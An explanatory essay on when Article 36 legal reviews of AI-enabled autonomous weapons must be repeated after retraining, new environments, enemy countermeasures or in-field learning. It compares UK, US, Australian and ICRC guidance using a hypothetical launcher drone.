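Lawyers agree that an important change to a weapon calls for a new review, but not on how important the change must be. Buchan thinks it must be "material". Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not qualify, but changing software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs would. The United Kingdom's published practice, which Buchan quotes from a 2016 document, sounds stricter because "any change" in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Australia's 2024 guide extends the legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan disagrees with continuous review and thinks Article 36 does not require it.

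If engineers retrain the launcher drone's classifier to ignore the enemy's tarpaulin, this probably changes the drone's capability under the British wording, so the drone needs a review. In the US Army, according to the Lieber Institute, soldiers who modify a fielded weapon invalidate its legal opinion only if they substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. The retrained drone still hunts launchers, so its intended use is the same, but its effects may differ if the new model makes new mistakes. The army therefore has to test the drone before it can decide whether another legal review is needed.

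New surroundings and new enemy tricks are harder to fit into these rules, because the weapon itself may not change. If lawyers approved the drone only for desert use, the approval doesn't cover using it in a town. The ICRC's guide offers the clearest basis for action if the enemy invents a pattern that fools the drone. It calls for a new review whenever new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even after purchase, and the destruction of one bus under a printed tarpaulin would be such evidence.

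The Pentagon has a separate rule for when to repeat its senior review, the approval by top officials. "Modified versions" of an approved autonomous weapon need a new senior review if their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

The mention of countermeasures is unusually helpful for adversarial data, but the wording is ambiguous. Read literally, the rule covers only a drone that somebody has modified. An unchanged drone that faces a new tarpaulin would need no new approval, while a drone repaired to handle the tarpaulin might, which would discourage the repair. The monitoring that the department also requires could lead to more tests of the unchanged drone, but would not require the senior officials to approve it again. A more sensible reading is that a substantial change in any of the five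 factors makes the weapon a modified version, even if the weapon itself is unchanged.

### Weapons that learn in use

The launcher drone's parameters are frozen before flight. If a drone adjusted its own parameters on the battlefield, it could come to differ from the version lawyers approved, even though nobody had modified it. Some states and scholars therefore want repeated reviews in the field.

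The purpose of Article 36 is to catch unlawful weapons before they are used. If a drone keeps learning after deployment, reviewing a new behaviour after the drone has used it in combat is too late. Each review must therefore cover what the drone does now and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review.

Suppose the software may lower the drone's attack threshold by up to 0.005 a day from a starting point of 0.90, and trials support any threshold down to 0.85. The next review must then take place within ten days. With a review every thirty days, the threshold could fall to 0.75, and for twenty days the drone could attack at scores that no lawyer had considered. Engineers could instead prevent the software from lowering the threshold below 0.85. Such a limit is easy to set for one number but much harder for a classifier with millions of parameters, where a small adjustment may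 change the label on an object nobody thought to test.

Not everything a weapon learns raises a new legal issue. If the drone learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving launcher, it is still pursuing the same goal, with no obvious extra risk to civilians. But if reviewers approved it on the assumption that it would strike no closer than 200 metres to a clinic, and it learns to strike within 150, it needs a new review even if it now hits more launchers. Buchan also requires a review after a material change. Someone has to watch the drone continuously to notice when a change becomes material, and if a thousand drones each learn from their own flights, each may have to be watched separately.

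### Reviews near the front

Participants at a 2025 symposium discussed what happens when an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising them. A Lieber Institute article that grew out of that discussion says armies may need to update their targeting software within hours. In the US Army, one office at headquarters reviews new weapons and substantial modifications, and the article calls that office a single point of failure that cannot keep up with the pace of change in Ukraine.

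The article makes three proposals. Lawyers in combat units could write preliminary reviews, which senior lawyers would finalise as the weapon matures. Headquarters could approve a basic system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. Headquarters could also set up a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI software to help sort them. The article also recommends that the Army define "substantial modification" more strictly, and raises the question of at what point retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

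Buchan accepts that commanders can review weapons with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, when the weapon uses AI. The second proposal partly addresses this problem if headquarters does the technical work in advance. Headquarters could approve the launcher drone together with a fixed set of trials, and allow a lawyer in the field to accept an update only if the new model makes no more mistakes on buses and lorries than the old one.

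The fixed trials would need to change with the update. In the symposium's example, engineers would teach the software that a large object covered in tyres may be a tank. Farmers often use old tyres to weigh down the sheets over their silage, so the updated software might mistake covered silage for a tank. Trials written before the enemy began covering tanks in tyres would probably not include a farmyard to test for this error.
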